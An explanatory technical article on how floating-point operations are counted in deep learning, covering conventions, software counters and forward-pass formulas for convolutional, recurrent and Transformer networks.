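# Counting algorithmic floating-point operations in deep learning, and the cost of the backward pass

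## Operations, compute graphs and the steps of training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers inside it. Training adjusts those numbers until the function gives useful outputs. Nearly all of the work is multiplying numbers and adding the results, so the total number of these operations is a natural measure of a training run's size. In *AI and compute* (2018), OpenAI preferred the total for a single model to the speed of a chip or the capacity of a data centre, because it seemed most likely to track how powerful the best models are.

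An algorithmic FLOP is one arithmetic operation that the mathematics of a network requires, whatever chip carries it out. Analysts usually estimate the total for a training run by counting the operations that turn an input into an output (the forward pass) and multiplying by three, on the grounds that working out how to adjust the network (the backward pass) takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass.

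### Floating-point operations

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation. In scientific notation, 6.02 × 10²³ has a few significant digits and an exponent of ten. A computer does the same in base two, storing a sign, a fixed number of digits and an exponent, so 0.15625 becomes 1.25 × 2⁻³. The point "floats" because changing the exponent moves it. One format can therefore cover both very large and very small numbers, though it rounds off digits that don't fit. The common formats use 64, 32 or 16 bits, and 16 bits are often enough for neural networks.

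A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) counts each addition, subtraction, multiplication or division as one FLOP. Lecture slides on Netlib, a repository of numerical software, instead count a division or a square root as four FLOPs and a logarithm as eight. The difference matters little for neural networks, because almost all of their arithmetic is multiplication and addition.

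### An amount or a speed

The same abbreviation is also used for a computer's speed, which causes confusion. FLOPs, with a plural s, are an amount of work, while FLOP/s is a rate, floating-point operations per second. Dividing the amount by the rate gives the time the work takes. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, gives the example of NVIDIA's H100 chip, which can reach about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, 10¹² FLOPs take about a thousandth of a second.

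Many writers use "FLOPS" or "flops" for either the number of operations or the number per second. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) uses "FLOPS" for speed and "FLOPs" for amount, so the two terms differ only in the capitalization of the last letter. By contrast, an NVIDIA performance guide uses "FLOPS" for the amount of work in a matrix multiplication, and EleutherAI, a research group, uses "FLOPs" for the throughput of a cluster.

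Confusing an amount of computation with a speed can invalidate an argument. In the discussion under *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”*, a LessWrong forum post, one commenter quoted a chat message with roughly this argument: the brain uses about 10¹⁶ flops and the language model GPT-3 needed about 10²³ flops for training, so GPT-3 had ten million times more computing than a brain. The first figure is an estimate of the brain's speed, but the second is an amount, so dividing the second by the first gives ten million seconds, or about 116 days of a brain running at the assumed rate. The post recommends FLOP for the amount and FLOP/s for the speed, which at least makes the "per second" visible.

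### Multiply-accumulates, and a stray factor of two

Most of the arithmetic in a network consists of multiply-accumulates, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Counting the multiplication and the addition separately gives two FLOPs per multiply-accumulate. Many chips carry out both as a single instruction, the fused multiply-add, so counting instructions gives one.

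The ambiguity is older than deep learning. In a 1981 guide to the MATLAB software, Cleve Moler defined a flop as a multiplication *and* an addition, together with the associated indexing and storage. Gene Golub and Charles Van Loan redefined it as a single operation in the 1989 edition of their textbook *Matrix Computations*, and most numerical analysts followed. Desislavov and colleagues found that computer-vision papers often count a multiply-accumulate as one operation, so they doubled those papers' figures to make them comparable with the rest. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, OpenAI uses 0.75 "GFLOPS" per image (here meaning billions of operations, although the capital S often means "per second") and then applies a separate factor of two. This gives 1.5 billion operations, close to the 1.42 billion FLOPs listed by Desislavov and colleagues, which already includes the doubling.

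*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for the forward pass that already includes the factor of two, but labels the result "add-multiply operations". A reader who takes that label literally could wrongly double the count again.

Counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations is the safer convention because, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* points out, chip makers usually count it as two when they advertise peak speed. If the amount of work counts it once and the speed counts it twice, the estimated running time is half what it should be. UT Austin's *Unit 1.5.3 Counting flops*, from an online course, attributes the makers' choice to marketing, since counting each fused multiply-add as one operation would halve the advertised speed.

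### Multiplying two matrices

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying matrices is the main thing that neural networks do. To multiply an m-by-n matrix by an n-by-p matrix, take each row of the first with each column of the second, multiply the entries in pairs, and add up the products. Here is a 2-by-3 matrix times a 3-by-2 matrix:

```
[1  2  3]     [ 7   8]     [ 58   64]
[4  5  6]  ×  [ 9  10]  =  [139  154]
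              [11  12]
```

The top-left entry of the product is 1×7 + 2×9 + 3×11 = 7 + 18 + 33 = 58. Computing it takes three multiplications and two additions, or five FLOPs. Each of the other three entries (64, 139 and 154) also takes five, so the whole product takes 20 FLOPs.

In general, the answer has m × p entries, and each needs n multiplications and n − 1 additions. The exact count is therefore mp(2n − 1), which people round to **2mnp**. For the small example, this rule gives 24 instead of 20, an overestimate of a fifth. The error shrinks as n grows, and at n = 4,096, an ordinary width for a language model, it is about one part in 8,000. The rule is exact if each running total starts from an existing number, because the first product then needs an addition too. UT Austin's derivation treats the operation this way, adding the matrix product to a matrix already in memory.

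### The compute graph

Writing a network as a compute graph makes its operations easier to count. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, describe a compute graph as a set of nodes, or "ops", that each perform one mathematical computation, with arrays of numbers passing between them. An op might multiply two matrices or apply a simple function to every entry of an array. The arrays are called tensors, and can be lists, matrices, or stacks of matrices with more dimensions.

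A network with two layers of weights has a short graph:

```
x → [multiply by W1] → z → [ReLU] → h → [multiply by W2] → y → [loss] → L

↑

target t
```

W1 and W2 are matrices of *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Most parameters are weights like these, which multiply other values. The tensors z, h and y hold *activations*, the values that the network computes anew for each input, using the same parameters until the next update. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Without a nonlinear function like this between the layers, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the second layer would add nothing.

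The compute graph describes the mathematics but not how any chip performs it, so Hestness and colleagues define their algorithmic FLOPs in terms of the ops in such a graph.

### One training step

Suppose the input is a pair of numbers, the output is one number, and the correct output for this input is 2. The starting values are:

```
x = [1  2]      W1 = [1    -1]      W2 = [0.5]      t = 2
                     [0.5   0]           [1  ]
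```

In the **forward pass**, the network computes its output from its input, one operation after another. Multiplying x by W1 gives z = [2, −1]. ReLU turns the negative entry into zero, so h = [2, 0]. Multiplying h by W2 gives y = 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 1.

The **loss** is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. Half the squared error is a common choice for a problem like this one, and here it gives L = ½(1 − 2)² = 0.5. Language models instead calculate the loss from the probability that the model gave to the correct next word or word fragment.

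The **backward pass** computes how the loss would change if each weight changed a little. A number's *gradient* is the rate at which the loss changes as that number changes. If the gradient is −2, raising the number by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.02. Backpropagation finds the gradients by starting at the loss and going through the graph in reverse.

The gradient for the output is y − t = −1, so the output ought to go up. Each weight in W2 multiplied one entry of h, and its gradient is that entry times −1, which gives −2 and 0. To get any further back, the computer also needs the gradients for h itself. These are the weights in W2 times −1, or [−0.5, −1]. ReLU had cut off the second entry, so small changes there have no effect, and what reaches z is [−0.5, 0]. Finally, each weight in W1 connects one entry of x to one entry of z, and its gradient is the product of the input on one side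 and the gradient on the other:

```
gradient for W1 = [-0.5   0]      gradient for W2 = [-2]
                  [-1     0]                        [ 0]
```

This procedure reuses x and h from the forward pass, so training must either keep the activations in memory until the backward pass uses them or recompute them.

**Weight update.** The computer moves each weight a small distance against its gradient. With a step size (the "learning rate") of 0.1, the 0.5 in W2 becomes 0.7, and the first column of W1 changes from 1 and 0.5 to 1.05 and 0.6. This is stochastic gradient descent, the simplest method. Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI count two FLOPs per weight for this update, because the computer multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and then adds the result to the weight.

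Running the forward pass again with the new weights gives 1.575 in place of 1. The loss has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.09.

### Batches, tokens and epochs

Real training runs process a *batch* of examples together instead of updating the weights after every example. In the graph above, x becomes a matrix with one row per example, and the weights are the same for every row. The computer adds up the gradients from the whole batch and then makes one update, so a training step is one forward pass, one backward pass and one update for one batch.

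Language models read text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Batch sizes can be ambiguous because some writers count sequences and others count tokens. For most of their runs, Kaplan and colleagues used batches of 512 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, or 524,288 tokens, and trained for 250,000 steps. Each of these runs therefore processed about 131 billion tokens. The training set held only about 22 billion, so each run went through it nearly six times. One complete pass through the training data is an *epoch*. When a report states only the size of the dataset, multiplying it by the number of epochs gives the amount of data the network processed.

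### Units

Training runs use so many operations that people write the totals as powers of ten or with metric prefixes such as giga (10⁹), tera (10¹²), peta (10¹⁵) and exa (10¹⁸). The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sets a training computation threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs.

Older papers often use the petaflop/s-day, which is the work a machine does in one day at a steady 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 10¹⁵ × 24 × 3,600 = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Despite the "/s" in its name, it is an amount of computation, just as a kilowatt-hour is an amount of energy. Some writers round it up to 10²⁰, which is about 16 percent too high. The EU threshold is about 116,000 petaflop/s-days.

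OpenAI's estimate of the compute used to train ResNet, an image classifier from 2015, uses most of these quantities. OpenAI started from 11.4 billion multiply-accumulates for one forward pass on one image. It multiplied this figure by two to get FLOPs, by three to cover both the forward and backward passes, by the 1.2 million images in the dataset, and by 128 epochs. The product is about 1.05 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 0.12 petaflop/s-days.

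## What counts as an algorithmic FLOP and what is left out

Besides doing arithmetic, a chip that multiplies two matrices calculates memory addresses, tracks its position in loops and fetches instructions. The amount of this extra work depends on the chip and the program, and it is hard to predict for machines that nobody has built. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu Research wanted to project the needs of future networks, so they defined algorithmic FLOPs to exclude this extra work.

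### The definition

An op's algorithmic FLOPs are the operations "required to perform the mathematical calculation" of that op. For a matrix multiplication, these are the multiplications and the additions that accumulate the products. The count excludes loop bookkeeping and the calculation of memory addresses and branch targets (the places in a program where execution can jump next). Integer arithmetic in the mathematical calculation counts too, despite the "floating-point" in the name.

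The first op in the small network above multiplies x by W1. It counts as six algorithmic FLOPs (eight by the 2mnp rule) on both a phone and an H100, even though the two devices execute quite different instructions.

FLOP counts don't depend on particular hardware, which makes them convenient for comparing training methods as well as models. For this reason, *Parallel Training of Deep Networks with Local Updates* (Laskin, Metz and colleagues, 2020) measured both total compute and training time in FLOPs. For time, it counted only the operations that have to happen one after another, assuming that a machine could process every example (and, for some methods, every layer) at once.

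### The overhead outside the count

Leaving out the other instructions is harmless only if they stay roughly in proportion to the arithmetic. Hestness and colleagues expect them to add "at most constant overhead per algorithmic FLOP". F FLOPs should then come with at most c × F other instructions, where c is a constant that does not depend on the network's size. They call this likely but do not measure it. Even if the limit holds, two networks with equal FLOPs could differ by a factor of up to 1 + c in the instructions they execute, if one has almost no overhead and the other has the maximum.

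The premise fails for ops that move data without doing any arithmetic, such as copying an array or reading a row from a table. They have zero algorithmic FLOPs but still take instructions, so no value of c is large enough for them. The premise also fails if each training step or run takes a fixed number of instructions S, for example to build the graph. The overhead per FLOP is then at least S/F, which grows without limit as the network gets smaller.

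The FLOP counts in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (Real, Moore and colleagues, 2017) left out the work of setting up networks, preparing images and starting training steps. In the paper's evolutionary search for good networks, computers repeatedly picked two networks from a population of 1,000, deleted the less accurate one, and trained a slightly altered copy of the other. Each search used 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs on average. A control experiment, in which the computers chose at random which networks to delete and copy, ran for the same time on the same hardware but used only 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, 450 times fewer. Random choice produced many small networks that trained quickly, so the uncounted work took up a large part of the time.

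Most of this overhead lies outside the compute graph, so the result does not contradict Hestness and colleagues' assumption about the instructions inside an op. But their assumption should not be extended to whole training runs when the networks are small. S/F shrinks for large networks, so Real and colleagues expected their estimate to be more useful for large architectures.

### Bytes, footprint and input/output

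Hestness and colleagues define three more measures that do not depend on a particular chip.

**Algorithmic bytes accessed** are the bytes that an op must read as inputs and write as outputs. Multiplying the two-element vector x by the 2×2 matrix W1 reads six numbers and writes two, for a total of 32 bytes at four bytes per number. The measure excludes intermediate values and ignores caches, the small, fast memories next to a processor. It underestimates memory traffic for large matrices, because the inputs do not fit in the cache and the chip has to fetch parts of them several times.

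As the batch size increases, FLOPs grow faster than the number of bytes accessed. Multiplying one row of 4,096 numbers by a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix takes about 34 million FLOPs and accesses about 67 million bytes. With a batch of 128 rows, the FLOPs rise 128-fold to 4.3 billion, but the bytes rise only to 71 million, because every row uses the same weights.

**Algorithmic memory footprint** is the minimum memory needed to run a training step. A tensor occupies memory from when one op produces it until the last op that needs it has used it, so peak memory use depends on the order in which the ops run. The footprint is the lowest peak across all valid orders.

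**Algorithmic IO** is the data that enters and leaves the model, such as training images read from a disk. It grows with the batch size but not with the size of the network. Hestness and colleagues did not study it further because they expected it to grow much more slowly than the computation.

Their projections for two future networks show that models of similar size can differ widely in FLOPs and memory access. A speech recogniser and an image classifier would each have about 730 million parameters, with memory footprints of 30 and 34 gigabytes. But with the batch sizes they chose (128 examples for speech and 32 for images), a training step would take 72 trillion FLOPs and access 2.8 trillion bytes for speech, compared with 28 trillion FLOPs and 0.4 trillion bytes for images.

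### How software counts a graph

Most counting programs go through the graph op by op and add up the FLOPs for each one. They calculate an op's FLOPs with a formula for that type of op, which uses the shapes of its tensors but not the values inside them.

Hestness and colleagues used a modified version of TFprof, a profiling tool for Google's TensorFlow framework. It attributed FLOPs and bytes to each operation while real training steps ran on NVIDIA chips. The counts varied between steps because a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time, runs until it finishes the longest example in the batch. They therefore averaged over 100 to 500 randomly chosen steps. They also released Catamount, a program that runs on an ordinary computer and can analyse a saved graph without training anything. It represents dimensions such as the batch size as symbols, so the result is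 a formula into which the user can put any sizes.

Real and colleagues published the code for their own count, which also relied on TFprof. It runs a single training step, checks which ops took any time, and adds up their FLOPs. The cost of one network is then

**F_t × N_t + F_v × N_v**

where F_t and F_v are the FLOPs for one batch in training and in validation (testing on held-out images), and N_t and N_v are the numbers of batches. Their formulas cover far more than matrix products. The list includes square roots, logarithms, comparisons, maxima and averages, and for adding two arrays the count is simply the number of elements in the result. Every type of op needs such a formula, since TensorFlow logs FLOPs only for ops that have one.

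PyTorch, another widely used framework, has a much shorter list. Its *flop_counter.py* contains formulas for matrix products, convolutions (which slide a small grid of weights across an image) and attention (which lets each token in a text draw on others). According to the documentation for *FlopCounterMode*, any other operation counts as zero FLOPs unless it breaks down into supported ones, though users can register their own formulas.

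In the forum thread *Issues on pytorch profiler FLOPs counting with with_flops=True*, a user found that PyTorch's separate profiler counts one FLOP per element for elementwise addition and multiplication of arrays. The profiler therefore counts a million FLOPs for adding two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, while the other PyTorch tool counts zero. The matrix product of the same two matrices takes two billion FLOPs, so the difference hardly matters in a network that consists mostly of matrix products.

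Counting a multiply-add as one FLOP instead of two can halve the total, which matters more than leaving out operations such as ReLU. Facebook's *Source code for fvcore.nn.flop_count* says that "Flop is not a well-defined concept" and counts a fused multiply-add as one. Its example is a small network in which a convolution turns a 10-by-10 image with three values per pixel into one with ten. After ReLU, a final layer connects the resulting 1,000 values to ten outputs. The total is 13,000, with 3,000 from the convolution, 10,000 from the final layer and none from ReLU. PyTorch's formulas give 26,000, and counting one comparison for each value that goes through ReLU would make it 27,000. In the discussion under *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*, one user noted that an early PyTorch counter also seemed to be counting multiply-accumulates. Doubling its figures brought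 them into line with those from the counter in XLA, Google's compiler for neural networks.

Some tools count FLOPs for only part of a training step. DeepSpeed, a Microsoft library for training large models, profiles only the forward pass, so the user has to work out the rest.

The alternative to reading the graph is to have the processor count the instructions it executes. According to the fvcore documentation, this total depends on the hardware and the implementation. It can also be wrong, because one instruction on a modern processor may operate on several numbers at once, and a tool that doesn't account for this can undercount by a factor of three or four. Counts from the graph can be wrong too. For example, fvcore may miss ops whose results only affect which branch of the program runs next.

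### Lookups

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding, which it looks up in a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The lookup takes no arithmetic, so Hestness and colleagues give this layer zero algorithmic FLOPs. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind Epoch's database of AI models, does the same. The table can still take up a lot of memory. In a large word-prediction model that Hestness and colleagues projected, it took 59.5 gigabytes, about half of the memory needed for a training step.

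An embedding lookup is equivalent to a matrix product. If a token is represented as a row of zeros with a single 1 at the token's index, multiplying that row by the embedding table gives the token's embedding. With V tokens in the vocabulary and W numbers in each embedding, the product takes 2VW FLOPs, and some researchers count the lookup that way. On some chips the full product is faster than the lookup, so a program may carry out all those multiplications.

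Counting an embedding lookup as a full matrix product can noticeably raise the total for small models. Epoch AI calculates that the original Transformer, a translation network from 2017, uses 310 million FLOPs per token in the forward pass, with vocabulary size V = 30,000 and width W = 1,024. Counting one lookup as a full product would add 61 million, or about a fifth. The share is smaller in deeper networks of the same width, because the lookup happens only once regardless of the number of layers.

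### Exponentials

Models use exponentials in softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. If an "operation" is a step in the mathematics, eˣ is one operation, like an addition. But a processor may need several additions and multiplications to approximate it, which is why the Netlib slides count a logarithm as eight FLOPs. Facebook's *Source code for detectron2.utils.analysis*, from an image-recognition library, lists exponentials among the ops to ignore, along with additions and divisions.

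Under Baidu's definition, an exponential could count as one FLOP or several, since either could be "the mathematical calculation". The choice makes little difference to the total here. A layer with 1,024 inputs takes 2,048 FLOPs to produce each score, and the softmax then computes one exponential per score. Even if that exponential counts as eight FLOPs, it adds only 0.4 percent.

### Multiplying by zero

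Counters normally include multiplications by zero, even though these contribute nothing to a sum and so are not "required" on a strict reading. In the small network above, ReLU set the second entry of h to zero, and the next op still multiplied that zero by a weight. A counter that uses only shapes cannot detect such zeros, and their positions depend on the input.

Other zeros are predictable. Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens, but when a model is trained to predict the next token, the software masks the scores for later tokens so that the model can't use them. In a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the mask leaves 524,800 of 1,048,576 scores, just over half. PyTorch's formula counts them all, as noted in a code comment, and Epoch AI's formula also uses the full sequence length for each token. This is accurate for a simple program that computes every score before masking. Faster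 programs skip much of the masked half, but PyTorch applies the same formula to them.

When a batch contains texts of different lengths, PyTorch can count the FLOPs for each text at its actual length. If the lengths are unavailable, it counts every text as if it had the maximum allowed length.

Epoch AI leaves out weights that a model does not use. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, contain many sub-networks, or "experts", but send each token through only a few of them, so Epoch AI counts only the active experts for each token.

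### Precision

The standard counts ignore numerical precision, although chips usually work faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. OpenAI counts any addition or multiplication as one operation, whatever its precision. Epoch AI doesn't apply a multiplier for number format either, and it reports integer operations instead for older models that used integers. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum posts, observes that people now commonly say "FLOP" whatever the type of number.

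US export controls on chips take precision into account. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* (Shafiq and Biewer, 2026) describes the score used in the rules, which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the format. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. A chip that performed twice as many 8-bit operations per second would get the same score. An analyst could weight a training total in the same way, but then the same network would have a different total in each format.

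Shafiq and Biewer also object that a FLOP is no longer the same unit on every chip. Their example is an accelerator from FuriosaAI that works with tensor contractions, a generalisation of matrix multiplication to arrays with more dimensions. They argue that it does more computation for each piece of data than a chip that multiplies ordinary matrices. This is a fair objection to comparing chips by their peak FLOP/s, but it has less force against algorithmic FLOPs, because a tensor contraction still consists of multiplications and additions, and grouping them differently does not change their number.

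### Strassen's method

Changing the algorithm, on the other hand, can change the number a great deal. Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices normally takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

```
[a  b]     [e  f]     [P1 + P4 - P5 + P7    P3 + P5          ]
[c  d]  ×  [g  h]  =  [P2 + P4              P1 - P2 + P3 + P6]

P1 = (a + d)(e + h)      P5 = (a + b)h
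P2 = (c + d)e            P6 = (c - a)(e + f)
P3 = a(f - h)            P7 = (b - d)(g + h)
P4 = d(g - e)
```

If a to h are the numbers 1 to 8, the seven products are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30. They combine to give 19 and 22 in the top row and 43 and 50 in the bottom row, as ordinary multiplication does.

When the letters stand for single numbers, Strassen's method takes 25 FLOPs instead of 12, because it needs 18 additions and subtractions where the ordinary method needs four. But the letters can also stand for blocks of a larger matrix. Multiplying two large blocks takes far more FLOPs than adding them, so avoiding one product in eight lowers the total once the full matrices are bigger than about 15 by 15.

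Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes 1.374 × 10¹¹ FLOPs with the ordinary method and 1.203 × 10¹¹, about an eighth less, with one round of Strassen's algorithm. The algorithm splits each matrix into blocks and can be applied again to multiply those blocks. Nine rounds, down to blocks of 8 by 8, reduce the total to 5.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs, or 39 percent of the ordinary method's count.

Ordinary matrix multiplication and Strassen's method give the same answer for every input, apart from rounding, so knowing what function an op computes doesn't determine its FLOP count. "Required" also can't mean the fewest operations that any method could use, because nobody knows that number for large matrices. Hestness and colleagues, Epoch AI and PyTorch all use formulas for the ordinary method. This is sensible because deep-learning software nearly always uses that method too, since Strassen's needs extra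 memory and tends to produce larger rounding errors. Still, a chip that used Strassen's method on large matrices would perform fewer operations than the op's algorithmic FLOP count.

The count therefore describes a chosen algorithm, not the function that the network computes. For example, PyTorch's formula for the backward pass of attention counts five matrix products, one of which recomputes the scores from the forward pass. A program that kept those scores in memory would need only four products to compute the same gradients. Algorithmic FLOPs are independent of hardware in the sense that the total for a given algorithm and set of counting rules is the same for every chip. Different algorithms or counting rules can give different totals for the same network.

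## Counting the forward pass

In the forward pass, each weight in a matrix multiplies one activation, and the product is added to a running total. This is one multiply-accumulate, or two FLOPs. If a network uses each of its N parameters once for every token, its forward pass takes about **2N FLOPs per token**. Training takes roughly three times as many because it also includes the backward pass.

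In a fully connected layer, every input connects to every output. With A inputs and B outputs, the layer has AB weights and takes 2AB FLOPs per token. The small network in the first section has six weights in two such layers, so the rule gives 12 FLOPs.

Many layers also add a trainable constant, called a bias, to each output. A bias takes one FLOP, compared with two for a weight, and there is only one bias for every A weights. Other small parameters also have little effect on the count. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained 16 small language models for *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, and including the parameters outside the weight matrices raised N by less than 0.1 percent in each model.

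The rule fails if the network doesn't use each weight exactly once per token, or if it does a lot of arithmetic that involves no weights. Epoch AI therefore bases its general estimate on twice the number of connections, not parameters. A weight that the network uses 100 times counts as 100 connections.

### Convolutions

A convolution slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Suppose each filter covers K by K pixels, each pixel has C values (channels), and the layer has D filters. At each output position, each filter multiplies each of K²C inputs by its corresponding weight and adds up the products, so all the filters together take **2K²CD FLOPs per output position**.

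The layer has K²CD weights regardless of image size. With 3-by-3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 filters, it has 36,864 weights, and each output position takes 73,728 FLOPs. An output of 56 by 56 positions takes 231 million FLOPs, or 6,272 per weight. If the filters move two pixels at a time, the output has a quarter as many positions, so the layer takes a quarter as many FLOPs while the number of weights stays the same.

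The formula for this layer in Epoch AI's documentation omits K and squares the height and width of the image. It would overcount the FLOPs in this example by a factor of about 350.

The parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how much compute an image network needs. Hestness and colleagues found that large ResNets take about 1,111 FLOPs per parameter for each training image. Each use of a weight takes six FLOPs in training, so the average weight is used about 185 times per image. This is far below the 3,136 in the example because most of a ResNet's weights are in its later layers, which produce much smaller grids.

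### Recurrent networks

Recurrent networks reuse weights over time. The LSTM (long short-term memory), a standard language model before the Transformer, reads a sequence one word at a time and carries information forward from earlier words. At each step, a layer of width h multiplies its input by four h-by-h matrices and its own previous output by four more. That makes 8h² weights per layer. The model also has an embedding table and an output layer, each with hv weights for a vocabulary of v words. With l layers, Hestness and colleagues estimate the number of parameters as

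**p ≈ 8h²l + 2hv**

The recurrent layers take 16h²l FLOPs per step and the output layer takes 2hv, while the embedding lookup takes none. Over a sequence of q steps, the forward pass therefore takes

**q(16h²l + 2hv) FLOPs**

The term 2hv counts the weights in two tables of hv weights each in the first formula, but in the second it counts the FLOPs needed to use one of those tables, at two FLOPs per weight.

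A recurrent model with two layers of width 1,024 and a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 37.3 million parameters. Its forward pass takes 54 million FLOPs per word, or 1.45 per parameter. This ratio is below two because more than a quarter of the parameters are in the embedding table. Widening the layers to 8,192 raises it to 1.87, since the recurrent weights grow with the square of the width and the embedding table grows only in proportion to it.

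A whole sequence takes 116 FLOPs per parameter in the smaller model and 149 in the larger one, approaching a limit of 2q, or 160. The 2N rule is therefore badly wrong if D is the number of sequences, but nearly right if D is the number of words and N excludes the embedding table. This fits the measurements of Hestness and colleagues, whose character-level model ran for 150 steps per sequence and used 900 training FLOPs per parameter, exactly six per step.

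Training usually takes six FLOPs per parameter per token, but some scientific models take more per unit of data, whichever unit is chosen for D. *UMA* (2025) describes a family of networks that predict the behaviour of atoms and pass information between each atom and its neighbours. With 30 neighbours per atom, training takes about 270 FLOPs per parameter per atom, or about nine per parameter per connection between neighbours.

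### A Transformer layer

Nearly all large language models are Transformers. A Transformer layer has an attention block, in which tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Let d be the model's width, the number of values that represent each token, and let n be the context length, the number of tokens in the sequence.

The attention block first multiplies each token's d numbers by three d-by-d matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It then computes the dot product of the token's query with every token's key, which takes 2d FLOPs per pair. Softmax turns these scores into proportions, which the block uses to compute a weighted average of the values, for another 2d FLOPs per pair. Finally, the block multiplies the result by a fourth matrix. Models split the d numbers among several attention heads that each make their own comparisons,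 but the heads together still cover d numbers, so the dot products and weighted averages take the same number of FLOPs.

The standard feed-forward block expands the d numbers to 4d and then reduces them back to d, using two matrices with 4d² weights each.

| Operation | Weights | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 3d² | 6d² |
| Scores | none | 2nd |
| Weighted average of values | none | 2nd |
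| Output of the attention block | d² | 2d² |
| Feed-forward block | 8d² | 16d² |
| **Total** | **12d²** | **24d² + 4nd** |

A model with L layers therefore has N ≈ 12Ld² parameters outside its vocabulary tables, and its forward pass takes 2N + 4Lnd FLOPs per token. The second term comes from multiplying activations by other activations in attention. These multiplications use no parameters, and their number grows with the context length n. The ratio of the second term to the first is n/(6d), so this term matters most in narrow models with long contexts.

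Newer designs change the matrices but often have a similar total. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) uses a feed-forward block with three matrices and an inner width of 8d/3, which again has 8d² weights. In many models, several query heads share one set of keys and values. This reduces the number of weights that produce the keys and values, but every query head still computes all its scores, so the 4nd term stays the same.

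The original Transformer, a translation model of width d = 1,024, provides a check. Its 18 attention blocks and 12 feed-forward blocks have 168d², or 176 million, weights, which take 352 million FLOPs for each pair of one source token and one translated token. The output layer adds 61 million and attention over 20-token sentences adds 1.5 million, for a total of 415 million. This is close to 426 million, which is double the 213 million parameters reported in "Attention Is All You Need". Epoch AI's figure of 310 million, quoted in the previous section, is too low because its calculation uses an input width of 64 instead of 1,024 for the attention blocks. With the corrected total, counting an embedding lookup as a full matrix product would add 15 percent instead of a fifth.

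### A model the size of GPT-3

GPT-3 has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a context of 2,048 tokens. The formula gives N = 12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 1.74 × 10¹¹ parameters, so multiplying by the weights takes about 2N ≈ 3.48 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token. Attention adds 4 × 96 × 2,048 × 12,288 ≈ 9.7 × 10⁹ FLOPs per token, or about 2.8 percent.

The other parts are smaller still. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the output layer takes 1.2 billion FLOPs, about 0.4 percent of the weight term. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) uses a fuller formula that counts the embedding lookup as a matrix product and each softmax score as three FLOPs. This would add 1.2 billion FLOPs for the lookup and 0.06 billion for softmax.

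At a context of 131,072 tokens, 64 times as long, the same model does most of its arithmetic in attention:

| Billions of FLOPs per token | Context 2,048 | Context 131,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the layers (2N) | 348 | 348 |
| Attention, all pairs of tokens | 9.7 | 618 |
| Attention, earlier tokens only | 4.8 | 309 |
| Output layer | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With all pairs counted, attention takes 1.78 times as many FLOPs as the weights, and the 2N rule omits almost two-thirds of the forward pass. With only earlier tokens counted, attention takes 0.89 times as many. The two terms are equal at a context of 6d (73,728 tokens) if all pairs are counted, and 12d (147,456 tokens) if only earlier tokens are.

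### Two versions of the attention term

Published formulas differ by this factor of two. Kaplan and colleagues give 2Lnd FLOPs per token for attention in the forward pass. The formula for Google's PaLM model, which engineers use to calculate what fraction of a chip's peak speed a training run achieves, implies twice as many. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues, 2023) gives this formula as 6N + 12LHQT FLOPs per token for training, where H is the number of heads, Q the size of each head and T the context length. The forward pass is a third of the training count, HQ is the width d, and T is Kaplan's n, so the attention term for the forward pass is 4Lnd.

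Causal masking, which stops each token from attending to later ones, can account for the difference. The first token attends only to itself, the second to two tokens, and the last to all n, so the average is (n + 1)/2. A program that skips the masked pairs therefore needs about 2nd FLOPs per token in each layer, while one that computes every score and then discards the masked ones needs 4nd.

Porian and colleagues interpret the smaller formula this way, and suggest that researchers who doubled it overlooked the masking. *Distillation Scaling Laws* also uses the smaller term, on the grounds that efficient programs skip the masked half.

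Kaplan and colleagues may not have halved the term for this reason. Their table has a single row for context-dependent arithmetic, labelled "Mask", and no separate row for averaging the values. The entry equals the FLOPs needed to compute the scores alone over all n tokens. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) arrives at the same formula by counting only the products of queries and keys, which it describes as the dominant part of the computation, although averaging the values takes just as many FLOPs. Leaving out one of two equal products gives the same total as skipping half the pairs in both, so the formula is right for an efficient causal model either way. It gives half the correct count for a model in which every token attends to the whole sequence, such as the encoder of a translation network.

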